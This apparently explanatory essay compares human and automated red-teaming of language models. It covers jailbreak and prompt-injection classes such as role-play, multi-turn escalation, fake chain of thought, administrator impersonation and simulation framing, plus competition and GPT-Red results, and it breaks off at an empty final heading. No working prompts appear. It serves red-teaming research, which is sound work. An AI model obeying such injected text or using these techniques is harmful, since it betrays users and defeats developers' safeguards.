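# What human-written attacks contribute that automated adversarial search misses

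## Jailbreaks, fuzzing and what the two have in common

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. People have written jailbreaks since chat models reached the general public in late 2022, and by 2023 researchers had built programs that write them too. AI companies now use both to test their models. Copying a program is easier than hiring many skilled people, so it matters whether people still find attacks that the programs miss. Much of the automated work borrows from fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Software engineers have studied fuzzing since 1990, and their findings are relevant to this question.

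### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and red teaming

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces hand-written jailbreaks to two weaknesses. One is that developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first aim against the second, for instance by assigning the model a character who refuses nothing. The other is that a model can interpret many more kinds of text than its safety training covered, so it may be able to interpret a request in a cipher or a rare language that is unlike anything it was trained to refuse. Attacks that exploit the same weakness in the same way form an attack class. Role-play is one class and encoding is another, but rewording a role-play prompt does not create a new class.

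A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, email or file, and meant to divert the model from its user's task. These attacks matter most for agents, which are models that browse, open documents and take actions for someone. The attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through a form field. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, where an outsider works against the user, from jailbreaking, where the user works against the model's designer.

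Developers attack their own models under the name of red teaming, a term from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The most obvious reason is to find and fix holes before outsiders use them, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes for a browser agent. Developers can also train a model to resist attacks by showing it many of them, but OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues that human exercises yield good examples that are too few and too similar for that purpose. Some teams also want a score for comparing models or defenses, which takes much more care to produce than repair, where a single working attack is useful.

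### How a person works on an attack

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for work or for fun. The group included professional security testers, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. The models they attacked and most of their specific tricks are now obsolete, but their way of working is less dated.

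An attack usually began with curiosity about whether the model would do something forbidden. The person tried a prompt, read the reply, guessed what had gone wrong and changed the wording or the whole idea. One interviewee compared this to "hacking at something with a machete". Another looked for problems in each result and traced them back to the phrase that had caused them. Some escalated, getting the model to comply with a small request and then asking for slightly more at each turn. When a conversation stopped being useful, they started a new one. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and they relied on intuition that they found hard to put into rules.

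They also constantly borrowed ideas from screenshots and group chats, and altered what others had posted. Few kept orderly records, though many thought they should. One tester worked systematically, listing ten or twenty lines of attack and trying each with a list of sensitive attributes such as age or gender. A program could easily generate these combinations once someone had listed the lines of attack.

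From these accounts, Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques. The evidence is self-reported, and the researchers first recruited people who were most active in online discussion, so the failures of less skilled attackers hardly appear. Still, the interviews show people rewording a prompt while keeping its underlying idea, and sometimes abandoning that idea for one of a different class. These switches between classes make human attackers interesting here, since a program can clearly reword prompts too.

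### The families of automated search

Automated search means any program that generates, tries and revises attacks without a person writing each one. The main types differ in how they produce the next attempt.

Gradient-based search uses the target model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to the prompt's tokens, the word fragments a model reads, would make a chosen reply more likely. The chosen reply is often one that opens by agreeing. GCG, a well-known method from 2023, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to tune a 20-token suffix. It also requires access to a model's parameters, although a suffix found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient methods unreliable against language models in 2025.

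Evolutionary search doesn't need such access. It keeps a population of prompts, alters or combines them, scores the results and uses the best to produce the next generation.

A prompted attacker is an ordinary language model instructed to attack another model. Its parameters stay fixed throughout the attack. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples, PAIR and TAP. In PAIR, the attacker rewrites its prompt based on the target's replies. TAP grows a tree of candidate prompts and prunes the weak ones to save queries.

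Reinforcement learning changes those parameters to make rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI trained its GPT‑Red attacker together with a varied set of defending models. The attacker earned reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned it for resisting attacks while still finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning reward and the attacker had to find new ones.

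Nasr and colleagues fit nearly all of this, and human red-teaming too, into one loop. A person or program proposes attacks, observes how they fare and uses the results to propose more. If that is right, people and programs differ mainly in which attacks they can propose and how many they can make. Fuzzing uses the same loop, in a setting where engineers can inspect every part of it.

### Fuzzing from the beginning

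The word "fuzz" goes back to Barton Miller and colleagues, who used it in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs drawn from a range that extends beyond its expected inputs. Testers hope that the program's developers never planned for some of them.

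Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, set out the procedure that most modern fuzzers follow. Take a program that opens image files. The tester first collects some images. Each of them is a seed, an input given to the search at the start, and together they make up the corpus. The fuzzer then

1. chooses a seed from the corpus;
2. applies a mutation operator, a rule that turns one input into another, for example by flipping a few bits;
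3. runs the program on the new file and records what happens;
4. adds the file to the corpus if the result was interesting, and goes back to the first step.

The loop ends when the fuzzer finds what the tester wanted or runs out of time. The results depend largely on what counts as "interesting", and fuzzers differ in how much they can observe.

A black-box fuzzer observes only the program's outward behavior, which in the simplest case means whether it crashed. As a result, it rarely reaches code that runs only under a specific condition. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) describes this difficulty. If a bug lies behind a check for one particular four-byte value, there are about 4.3 billion possible values. Random guessing will take about that many runs on average, because a failed guess doesn't bring the fuzzer any closer to the right value.

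A coverage-guided fuzzer, the most common kind of "gray-box" fuzzer, also uses code coverage, a measure of how much of the program the inputs have exercised. *EmbedFuzz* (2024) explains that the tester adds small instructions to the program that report when an input reaches code no earlier input had reached. The fuzzer keeps such an input and mutates it further, even if nothing has crashed. In the example, suppose the program checks the four bytes one at a time. Each correct byte then leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps the file and needs about 256 guesses for each byte, or roughly a thousand in all. If the program compares all four bytes at once, coverage gives no such help. AFL++, which *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (2026) cites as a widely used fuzzer, combines this feedback with a genetic algorithm.

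White-box fuzzers go further and analyze the code to find inputs that would pass a check, which takes time. Klees and colleagues cite a 24-hour comparison in which AFL, the forerunner of AFL++, found 68 bugs and a white-box tool found 16.

The four-byte check also helps define what it means for a search to miss something. Random changes to a file can in principle produce any file of that length, so the one that passes the check is in the reachable set, meaning all the inputs a search could ever produce from its seeds. But with a budget of a million runs, the black-box fuzzer has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of producing it. For most purposes, that puts the file outside the fuzzer's practical reach, which is the set of inputs it will produce with a stated probability within a stated budget. Such a fuzzer may find its last new bug early and then run for days without finding another. Engineers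 call the stage when a search has almost stopped finding anything new saturation, and it can begin while many bugs remain.

### From programs to language models

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *GPTFUZZER*, carried this loop over to jailbreaks, and most of the terms have an obvious partner.

| Fuzzing software | Attacking a language model |
|---|---|
| Program under test | Target model |
| Seed: often a well-formed file | Seed: a prompt, often one a person wrote |
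| Mutation operator: flips or replaces bits | Mutation operator: rewords, extends or combines prompts |
| Crash | Harmful reply, or an obeyed injection |
| Crash detector | Judge |
| Code coverage | No accepted counterpart |

The likeness is weak in the last two rows.

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with neuron coverage. In its simplest version, this is the share of a neural network's small computing units, called neurons, whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold on at least one test input. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several more elaborate measures on transformer language models, the design behind today's chat models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with added noise, so coverage rises with new inputs of any sort, almost regardless of whether they expose a fault. The measures were better at tracking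 how varied a set of inputs was. Using them to guide the generation of inputs produced a few percent more adversarial examples (the paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%). The study included older, smaller models such as BERT and GPT-2 alongside LLaMA and did not look at jailbreaks in particular, so a better measure may yet be found, but there is no accepted one now.

An attack search can still be guided. A judge may grade replies on a scale, and a gradient indicates which wording makes the model more likely to comply. But both measure progress towards one goal, whereas coverage shows what the tests have not yet reached. Without coverage, a testing team whose search has stopped finding attacks cannot easily tell whether the model is robust or the search is stuck in one area. Coverage is an imperfect guide in software too, where it may correlate only weakly with the number of bugs found, but it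 identifies code that nobody has run.

The other difficulty is deciding whether an attack succeeded. A crash is usually easy to confirm, but whether a reply is harmful enough to count is a judgment, made by a person, a language model or a simple program that looks for certain words. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that studies seldom spell out their criteria. They examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in one well-known test set and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the developer's policy.

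Judges also err unevenly, so their errors do not cancel out when success rates are compared. Let *a* be the true share of successes, *t* the share of true successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected measured rate is then *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models are equally vulnerable, with *a* at 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. The same can happen between methods of attack. Strings of gibberish, typical of gradient-based search, may provoke rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance, which would inflate the program's success rate relative to a person's. A search can also find attacks that fool its judge without breaking the model, so Nasr and colleagues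 checked all their attacks by hand.

An attack success rate can measure the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals, meaning particular forbidden answers, that the attacker obtains at least once. The two can differ widely. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published rates usually count goals. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so an attack that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. In a test on Llama 2, a model from 2023, the researchers sent plain requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. By this measure, a program that makes thousands of attempts will look stronger than a person who makes ten, whatever the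 quality of their ideas.

Counting distinct attacks is harder still, and fuzzing has a similar problem with counting distinct bugs. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs that a standard method had labeled unique and found that nine fixes to the program resolved all of them. A large set of successful jailbreaks may likewise contain only a few classes of attack.

These difficulties leave room for disagreement about what human attackers contribute. Nasr and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that experts still routinely find attacks where automated search has failed. OpenAI's results with GPT‑Red, published in July 2026, support the opposite view, that automated attackers have overtaken people. The method of Yu and colleagues is based on the idea that human-written attacks are most useful as seeds for automated search.

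## The case that people find attacks that automated search does not

Nasr and colleagues argue, partly from history, that people still find attacks that programs miss. In computer security, they write, algorithms alone rarely produce the best attacks. Attackers use software to record network traffic or launch known exploits, but a new attack usually depends on a person's ingenuity. In research on image classifiers, by contrast, simple algorithms that need little computation turned out to be far better than any human at altering an image very slightly so that the classifier mislabels it.

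When researchers began attacking language models, many reused methods that had worked on images. Nasr and colleagues think this was a mistake. An algorithm can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but it can only change a prompt by swapping one token for another, and a small change of wording can alter the model's reply in large and unpredictable ways. The resulting programs were slow, used a lot of compute and were hard to tune, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely beat them.

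Nasr and colleagues name fuzzing and password cracking as exceptions, areas of computer security where programs do find the attacks because the attacker can state the task as a fairly simple search problem. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether jailbreaking is, or could become, that kind of problem. One reason to doubt it is that jailbreaking has nothing like code coverage to guide the search. On the other hand, a mutation operator built from a language model can invent a new pretext instead of only flipping bits as an ordinary fuzzer does.

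The researchers do not dismiss automated search, but they reject the inference that a defense is robust because a program failed to break it. They broke 12 published defenses, most of them with success rates above 90%, and several of those results came from programs alone. Some of their programs also did better with human help. MELON is a defense that runs an agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. An evolutionary search with no knowledge of MELON beat it 76% of the time on one model. When the researchers told the search how MELON works, its success rate rose to 95%.

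### The 29-scenario comparison

Their direct evidence comparing human attackers with automated ones comes from an online prompt injection competition they held, with over 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. It used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent does office and travel tasks with simulated tools. Entrants wrote text to plant in the material the agent would read, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. The organizers hid the models' names and did not tell entrants about any defenses. They awarded more points for shorter attacks, so entrants had a reason to keep working on a scenario they had already broken.

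The competing program was an evolutionary search with Gemini 2.5 Pro as its mutation operator. Gemini read a selection of earlier attempts and their results, then wrote eight new ones at a time. Another language model graded each attempt from 1 to 10 to guide the search. To keep its attempts varied, the program stored the best ones of different lengths and types separately. It could make up to 800 queries (individual trials against the target) per scenario.

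The competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defense with a model such as GPT‑5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the entrants broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). Only three entrants tried all 29. The best of them broke about 22 (75%), and the other two did worse than the search.

Nasr and colleagues qualify these numbers. The perfect human score pools everyone who tried a scenario, usually fewer than 500 people but still a large group. The search ran only once per scenario, with no restarts, although its results varied a lot from run to run. People also put very different amounts of effort into different scenarios, so even the individual scores are hard to compare with the search's.

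Nasr and colleagues also say that people need fewer queries than automated search, with the best participant needing as few as 50. That figure appears to count only one person's queries, leaving out those of everyone else working on the same scenario.

### How much of the perfect score is due to numbers

If 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, by the same formula as for repeated attempts. Such a crowd would break all 29 scenarios about 60% of the time, even though each member working alone would break fewer than one on average.

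So the perfect score is poor evidence of human ingenuity, since a large group of weak attackers could have produced it. The entrants weren't necessarily weak, since someone who breaks about 22 of 29 scenarios clearly has far better than a 2% chance on most of them. But that person beat the search by only about two scenarios, and was the best of three. If the search had an independent 69% chance on each scenario, its total would typically vary by two or three scenarios between runs, so a second run could easily have closed the gap.

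For a given average success rate, restarting the search helps less the more the scenarios differ in difficulty. If all 29 scenarios had the same 69% chance of being broken in each run, three runs would break about 28. But some scenarios may be harder for this program. If every run broke the same 18 scenarios and had a 2 in 11 chance of breaking each of the other 11, one run would still break 20 on average, but three runs would break only about 23. In the extreme case, every run would break the same 20 scenarios, and restarting would add none of the other nine.

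Nasr and colleagues' other results suggest that they do differ. In a larger test on 80 AgentDojo tasks, the search succeeded on every task against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense, but on only 47% against GPT‑5 Mini with the Spotlighting defense. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well short of its limit. The researchers still expect that several parallel runs would succeed often against GPT‑5 Mini. They may be right, but the simple formula would overstate the gain.

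The formula can overstate what a crowd achieves too, since some scenarios are hard for everybody. But 200 people know different things and think of different attacks to try. Repeated runs of one program share a mutation operator and a set of instructions, so if one run fails on a scenario, the next is more likely to fail as well. The better case for people therefore rests on the variety of their ideas. The comparison did not test this directly, although the researchers noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks.

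### People who could hold a conversation

An older study found a much wider gap. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red teamers attack four defenses built on Llama 3 8B, a small model now long out of date. The attackers pursued 240 goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For each goal, one person had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer in a chat of any length. If the result was only partial, or a reviewer rejected it, someone else started from scratch, with at most three people per goal.

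The researchers also tested three of the defenses against six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and Yu and colleagues' GPTFuzzer. The table gives the share of goals reached. The combined figure counts a goal if any of the automated attacks reached it.

| Defense | People | Programs combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% |

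Li and colleagues summarize this as human success above 70% on defenses with reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. This fits LAT and CYGNET best. People fell well short of 70% on RR, and automated attacks did well against DERTA. The zero for CYGNET comes from its developers' own paper, whose setup may have differed, so it can't be fairly compared with the human figure.

The whole comparison is also uneven, because each of the six programs had to succeed with a single prompt, while people could send a message, read the reply and build on it. People used more than one turn in 91.6% of their successful attacks on HarmBench goals, so they succeeded in one turn on only about 6% of the goals across the four defenses, no better than the programs' combined results on RR and LAT. People could surely have succeeded in one turn more often if they had been asked to try, but the results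 don't show whether they were better attackers or just benefited from having several turns.

Other differences favored one side or the other. Human attackers could adjust how random the model's replies were. Two of the programs could use the model's internal parameters, which people could not see. Human attackers also cost far more than the programs, and their successes had to pass a stricter check. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as proof that human red teaming is superior.

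They left out Crescendo, an automated attack that did use several turns, because its code was not available. Researchers have since built stronger ones. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) divides the work among several language models. One plans a persona and a route from a harmless topic to the forbidden one, another conducts the chat, and a third grades every reply from 1 to 5. When the grade falls, another component rewrites the attacker's last message. If a plan runs out before the seven-turn limit, the planner extends it.

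This system reached 85.5% of its HarmBench goals on the ordinary version of Llama 3 8B, compared with 34.5% for GCG and 18.7% for PAIR. It reached 98.1% on DeepSeek V3 and 91.8% on a version of Llama 3 8B given extra training against multi-turn attacks, where the best earlier method reached 21.4%. Rahman and colleagues had tuned their system's settings on that hardened version, which may be why it did better there than on the ordinary one.

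These rates are as high as the human ones from 2024, but Rahman and colleagues did not test the four defenses that Li and colleagues used. They also relied on GPT‑4o as the judge. Li and colleagues had found that GPT‑4o often accepted incomplete or irrelevant answers to automated attacks, so they had people check every success it reported. Some of the 85.5% may therefore be false successes.

Giving the same program more turns is a better way to measure their value. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% for an automated attacker with five turns and 35% for single-turn attempts. That 51-point gap is about as large as the gap between people and programs on RR and LAT. *MultiBreak* (2026) likewise found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts aimed at the same goals. However, success rates vary widely between studies. In *FERRET* (2026), which describes another multi-turn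 attacker, human labelers judged 27.4% of 1,000 examples successful, compared with 6% of its single-turn examples.

Even so, a program with five turns gets more feedback and more chances to adjust than a program with one. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that a multi-turn method may score higher because of better prompts, better decisions about when to change direction, or a larger search budget. Published comparisons usually test whole systems, which makes these causes hard to separate.

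*M2S* (2025) rewrote each of the successful human conversations from Li and colleagues as a single prompt, for instance by arranging the turns in a numbered list. The rewritten versions succeeded more often than the original conversations, although some tactics worked only as a conversation. Many of these attacks therefore did not need several turns once somebody had written them. The turns may have mattered more for finding the attack, because they let a person see how the model reacted and decide what to try next. If so, the content of the human attacks was effective on its own, and a program limited to single prompts could in principle have produced it.

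The red teamers' comments suggest that they succeeded by forming theories about each defense and adapting their attacks to it. Several noticed that the RR model produced gibberish whenever certain words came up, so they agreed on substitute terms with the model before asking for anything harmful. Another had often beaten CYGNET by getting the model to state the opposite of what it meant, but this almost never worked on LAT, so the attacker switched to asking for a different tone.

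This may explain why the automated scores predicted the human ones poorly. The programs did about equally well against RR and LAT, at 8.3% and 10.0%, but people's success rate was almost 24 percentage points higher against LAT. A developer who relied on the automated scores would have seen little reason to prefer either defense.

Much of the gap in the 2024 study probably came from the extra turns. Nobody has shown how much of the gap would remain if a modern multi-turn program attacked the same four defenses under the same judge.

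### The large public competitions

Competitions with more participants have since tested agents built on newer models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long one in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, such as getting a medical clerk agent to reveal another patient's records. They succeeded over 62,000 times and broke every model on every type of target behavior.

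Only about 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but there were so many that, by the pooling argument, such a clean sweep is not surprising. The success rate per user session, which the organizers prefer, was 12.7% overall, 27.1% for prompt injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organizers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4‑mini failed in the same way, although neither had been in the competition, so the entrants had not tailored their attacks to them. Many of the human attacks evidently exploited weaknesses that different models share.

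A later competition had a less one-sided result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analyzed 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. People succeeded 8,648 times, and the success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

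On Claude Opus 4.5, the whole crowd broke only 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) in the main rounds, despite making about 12,000 attempts, or around 320 per scenario. If 140 people had each had a 2% chance of breaking each scenario, they would have broken about 94% of them. A crowd can therefore fail when the target is robust enough and the standard for success is strict, so the perfect human score on the 29 scenarios is not a general rule.

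Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts on every model. The count includes reuse of the same idea, and the researchers link some of the sharper rises to the discovery of a template that entrants then applied elsewhere. Successes can therefore keep rising long after new classes of attack have stopped appearing, so the trend doesn't establish that human attackers were far from saturation.

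The researchers looked for such templates by grouping successful attacks with nearly identical wording. The largest group presented the agent's situation as a simulation, and with only small changes it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four largest groups came from a single person, while the fifth had several contributors. The top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes.

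One person's template working in half of the scenarios is better evidence for human ingenuity than the pooled scores are. With hundreds of people trying, someone might break each scenario by luck, but luck is a poor explanation for that template's success. The result also suggests that the valuable contribution comes from a small number of people.

Neither competition shows whether a program would have found the same templates, because the organizers did not report running an automated attacker on the same scenarios. OpenAI later ran GPT‑Red on scenarios from a human competition, and it did better than the human attackers.

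## The case that automated attackers have overtaken people

The case for automated attackers begins with persistence. A person tends to give up after 30 failures, while a program can fail 600 times and keep going. A program that can query its target also changes its attack in response to each reply. Its developers can improve it faster than people improve, by giving it more computing power or rebuilding it on a newer model. They can also run as many copies as they can pay for, whereas a company can't copy its best human attacker.

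In an earlier post, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers produced plenty of examples but often repeated known strategies or tried new ones that didn't work. The crowd beat the automated attacker in the 29-scenario comparison, but that attacker was a general-purpose model instructed to attack. GPT‑Red was trained specifically to attack, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it beat people by a wide margin.

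### The Crucible study

The largest direct count of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a free website where people practice attacking language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. In many challenges, the user had to extract a secret that a model had been instructed to protect. In others, the user had to make the model output an exact phrase, or misuse a database or command line that the model controlled. The site verified each solution with a signed token, so the results largely avoid the problem of unreliable judges.

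The researchers report a success rate of 69.5% for automated attacks and 47.6% for manual ones. Both figures are shares of user–challenge pairs, so a user who tries four challenges contributes four pairs. A pair counts as a success if the user ever solves the challenge, however many prompts it takes. Only 1.97% of individual prompts succeeded. The researchers also write that 5.2% of users automated their attacks, but this seems to be a share of pairs too, because their results for the separate challenges add up to about 6,630 pairs, of which 347 involved automation.

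| How the user worked on the challenge | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With a program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both | 187 | 63.1% |

Mulla and colleagues combined the last two rows to get 69.5%. The headline comparison is therefore between people who used a program at some point and people who never did. A user who both typed prompts and used a program may have succeeded with a typed prompt.

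Automated attacks did better than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on many of them only a handful of users had automated. The gap doesn't seem to come from automated users choosing easier challenges. If manual users had divided their efforts among the challenges as automated users did, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve. Nobody solved two of the challenges by hand, but only about 20 people had tried. Leaving those two out narrows the adjusted gap from about 21 percentage points to 17.

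Differences in skill and effort are harder to rule out. Someone who writes a program to attack a model probably knows more about models than the average visitor and has decided that the challenge is worth the effort. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so many of the manual failures may come from people who typed a few prompts and left. The sorting method made this worse. The researchers labeled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and two language models to help sort the rest, so casual visitors were almost automatically counted as manual. A fairer test would randomly assign people to work with or without a program.

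When people did succeed by hand, they were typically about five times faster. Mulla and colleagues attribute this speed to human intuition on challenges that reward a creative idea. One user got a model to reveal its secret on the twelfth attempt by turning the request into a guessing game. A program attacking a protected database succeeded on attempt 614, with a slight misspelling of a forbidden name. But the researchers point out that nobody bothers to automate a challenge they can solve in five minutes, which makes manual work look fast. Manual solutions were also 6.7 times faster on a challenge that the researchers classify as systematic exploration, so the advantage was not limited to creative challenges.

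People also wrote the programs and chose the idea that each one varied. All seven researchers work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and gives its users sample code for automating attacks, so they have some stake in automation looking worthwhile. Many of the targets, such as GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, are long out of date. The study is fairly good evidence that people who use programs solve more challenges than people who don't, but it can't show how well the programs would do on their own.

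### How GPT‑Red learned to attack

With GPT‑Red, no person writes the attacks. OpenAI started from GPT‑5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by reinforcement learning with roughly as much computing power as it spends on that stage for a recent GPT‑5 model. The method is called self-play because the attacker and its opponents learn together. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The training system chooses a task, such as making slides from downloaded market reports, and a model to carry it out. This model is the defender.
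2. The system chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, usually the result of a tool call. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender send a secret key to an outside server.
3. The attacker sees a limited part of the situation, typically the user's latest message and the text it may alter. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
4. The attacker submits a final version, and the system discards the trial runs.
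5. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not control. A rejected attack earns nothing.
6. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
7. The system scores both models on the outcome and updates them.

The trial runs in the third step give GPT‑Red much of its strength. A query can return the defender's whole response, feedback from judges and the probabilities the defender assigned to each token. Those probabilities show whether a failed attempt came close, much as a fuzzer can detect partial progress when a program checks four bytes one at a time. An outsider attacking a finished product would often have less information. In one exercise, GPT‑Red found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possible values.

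OpenAI also tested how much adaptation helps, using an attacker with no special training. For the same number of queries, it succeeded on more problems when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made each attempt independently, especially when the number of queries was large. Repeated attempts alone therefore don't fully explain what such programs achieve.

Training also helps the attacker. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, GPT‑5.5 had the same tools as GPT‑Red and kept up with it on the easy tasks, but stalled on the harder ones while GPT‑Red continued to make progress. Training against a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow range of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders. Variety matters because a large set of automated attacks may be mostly one attack repeated, as Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt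 injection thousands of times*.

GPT‑Red has also beaten a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack was disguised as a message from a trusted administrator. People often use this tactic too. In their competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted about 111,000 attempts that impersonated the user or someone in authority.

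### GPT‑Red against the competition's attacks

OpenAI compared GPT‑Red with people on scenarios from that competition, held in late 2025. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT‑Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and people on 13%, with both attacking GPT‑5.1 independently. The technical paper describes a slightly different procedure, in which the researchers took a dataset of scenarios with human-written attacks, removed each attack and had GPT‑Red write a new one. The paper reports the result as an average attack success rate, not as a share of scenarios. These details suggest that the human figure comes from replaying stored attacks on GPT‑5.1.

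If so, people had probably written most of those attacks for other models. GPT‑5.1 was in only the second of the competition's two main rounds and received the fewest attempts of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues later compiled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, and only 109 of them, about 4%, had succeeded on GPT‑5.1.

The competition's own results also suggest that people did better than 13% against GPT‑5.1. The organizers took at most nine attacks per scenario for each model, so the 109 attacks must come from at least 13 scenarios, or 35% of the 37 in the main rounds. When the organizers reran attacks on the GPT and Claude models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. A set of only attacks that had beaten GPT‑5.1 should therefore have scored far above 13%. OpenAI used its own copy of the competition, and its scenarios or settings may have differed; for instance,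 the competition ran GPT‑5.1 with its reasoning turned off. It's unclear from these figures exactly what the 13% measures, but they make it a poor estimate of what people can do against GPT‑5.1.

In the fairest comparison OpenAI reports, GPT‑5.5, which lacked GPT‑Red's training, wrote a single attack for each scenario without trying it on the defender. Stored human attacks can't adapt to a new defender either, so this put the two on more equal terms. GPT‑5.5 did about as well as the people. It did much better once it could query the defender, and GPT‑Red did better still.

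The case for automation rests on query access and large-scale training, so it is reasonable to count them in GPT‑Red's favor. But people can query a model too, and the comparison doesn't show how well a person would have done with a day to work on GPT‑5.1. The competition hid the models' names from its entrants, while GPT‑Red had trained against related models. The entrants also usually had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its final reply, and OpenAI's description of the comparison doesn't specify whether GPT‑Red had to do the same. An 84% success rate is still very high, and GPT‑Red would probably beat most individual attackers at this task, but the size of its lead over a person with equal access is unknown.

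### What people supplied

OpenAI cautions in a footnote that GPT‑Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. This is likely because people at OpenAI set the limits of its training. They built the environments, mostly by adapting tasks they already used to train models, and decided which text an attacker could alter, what goals it could have, which attacks broke the rules and what counted as success. Within those limits, GPT‑Red can find a new way to make an agent leak a key, but it gets no reward for finding a danger that nobody has listed.

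People sometimes notice dangers that an automated attacker's goals leave out. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that testers of GPT‑4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice unintentionally. An automated attacker rewarded only for listed goals would not have been rewarded for finding this.

GPT‑Red's best claim to originality is a class of attack called fake chain of thought. The planted text imitates the model's private reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. OpenAI calls the class novel and says an early version of GPT‑Red found it. It also says these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT‑5.1. The discovery is evidence against the view that automated attackers only reword familiar ideas.

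People were using the same idea in late 2025, however. Dziemian and colleagues found it in 13,878 of the competition's attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies they identified, at 4.3%. That rate covers 13 models and a stricter test, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's 95%. OpenAI describes its discovery as independent, and the competition's results are no reason to doubt that. The program was evidently able to find a new class of attack in practice.

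GPT‑Red has had less training on images, on attacks that take several turns and on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, though OpenAI plans to expand all three. For now, its results are mainly about prompt injection. The competition also allowed only a single piece of planted text and no conversation, so the comparison leaves out the setting in which Li and colleagues saw people do best in 2024. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red teaming alongside GPT‑Red.

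### How quickly stored human attacks age

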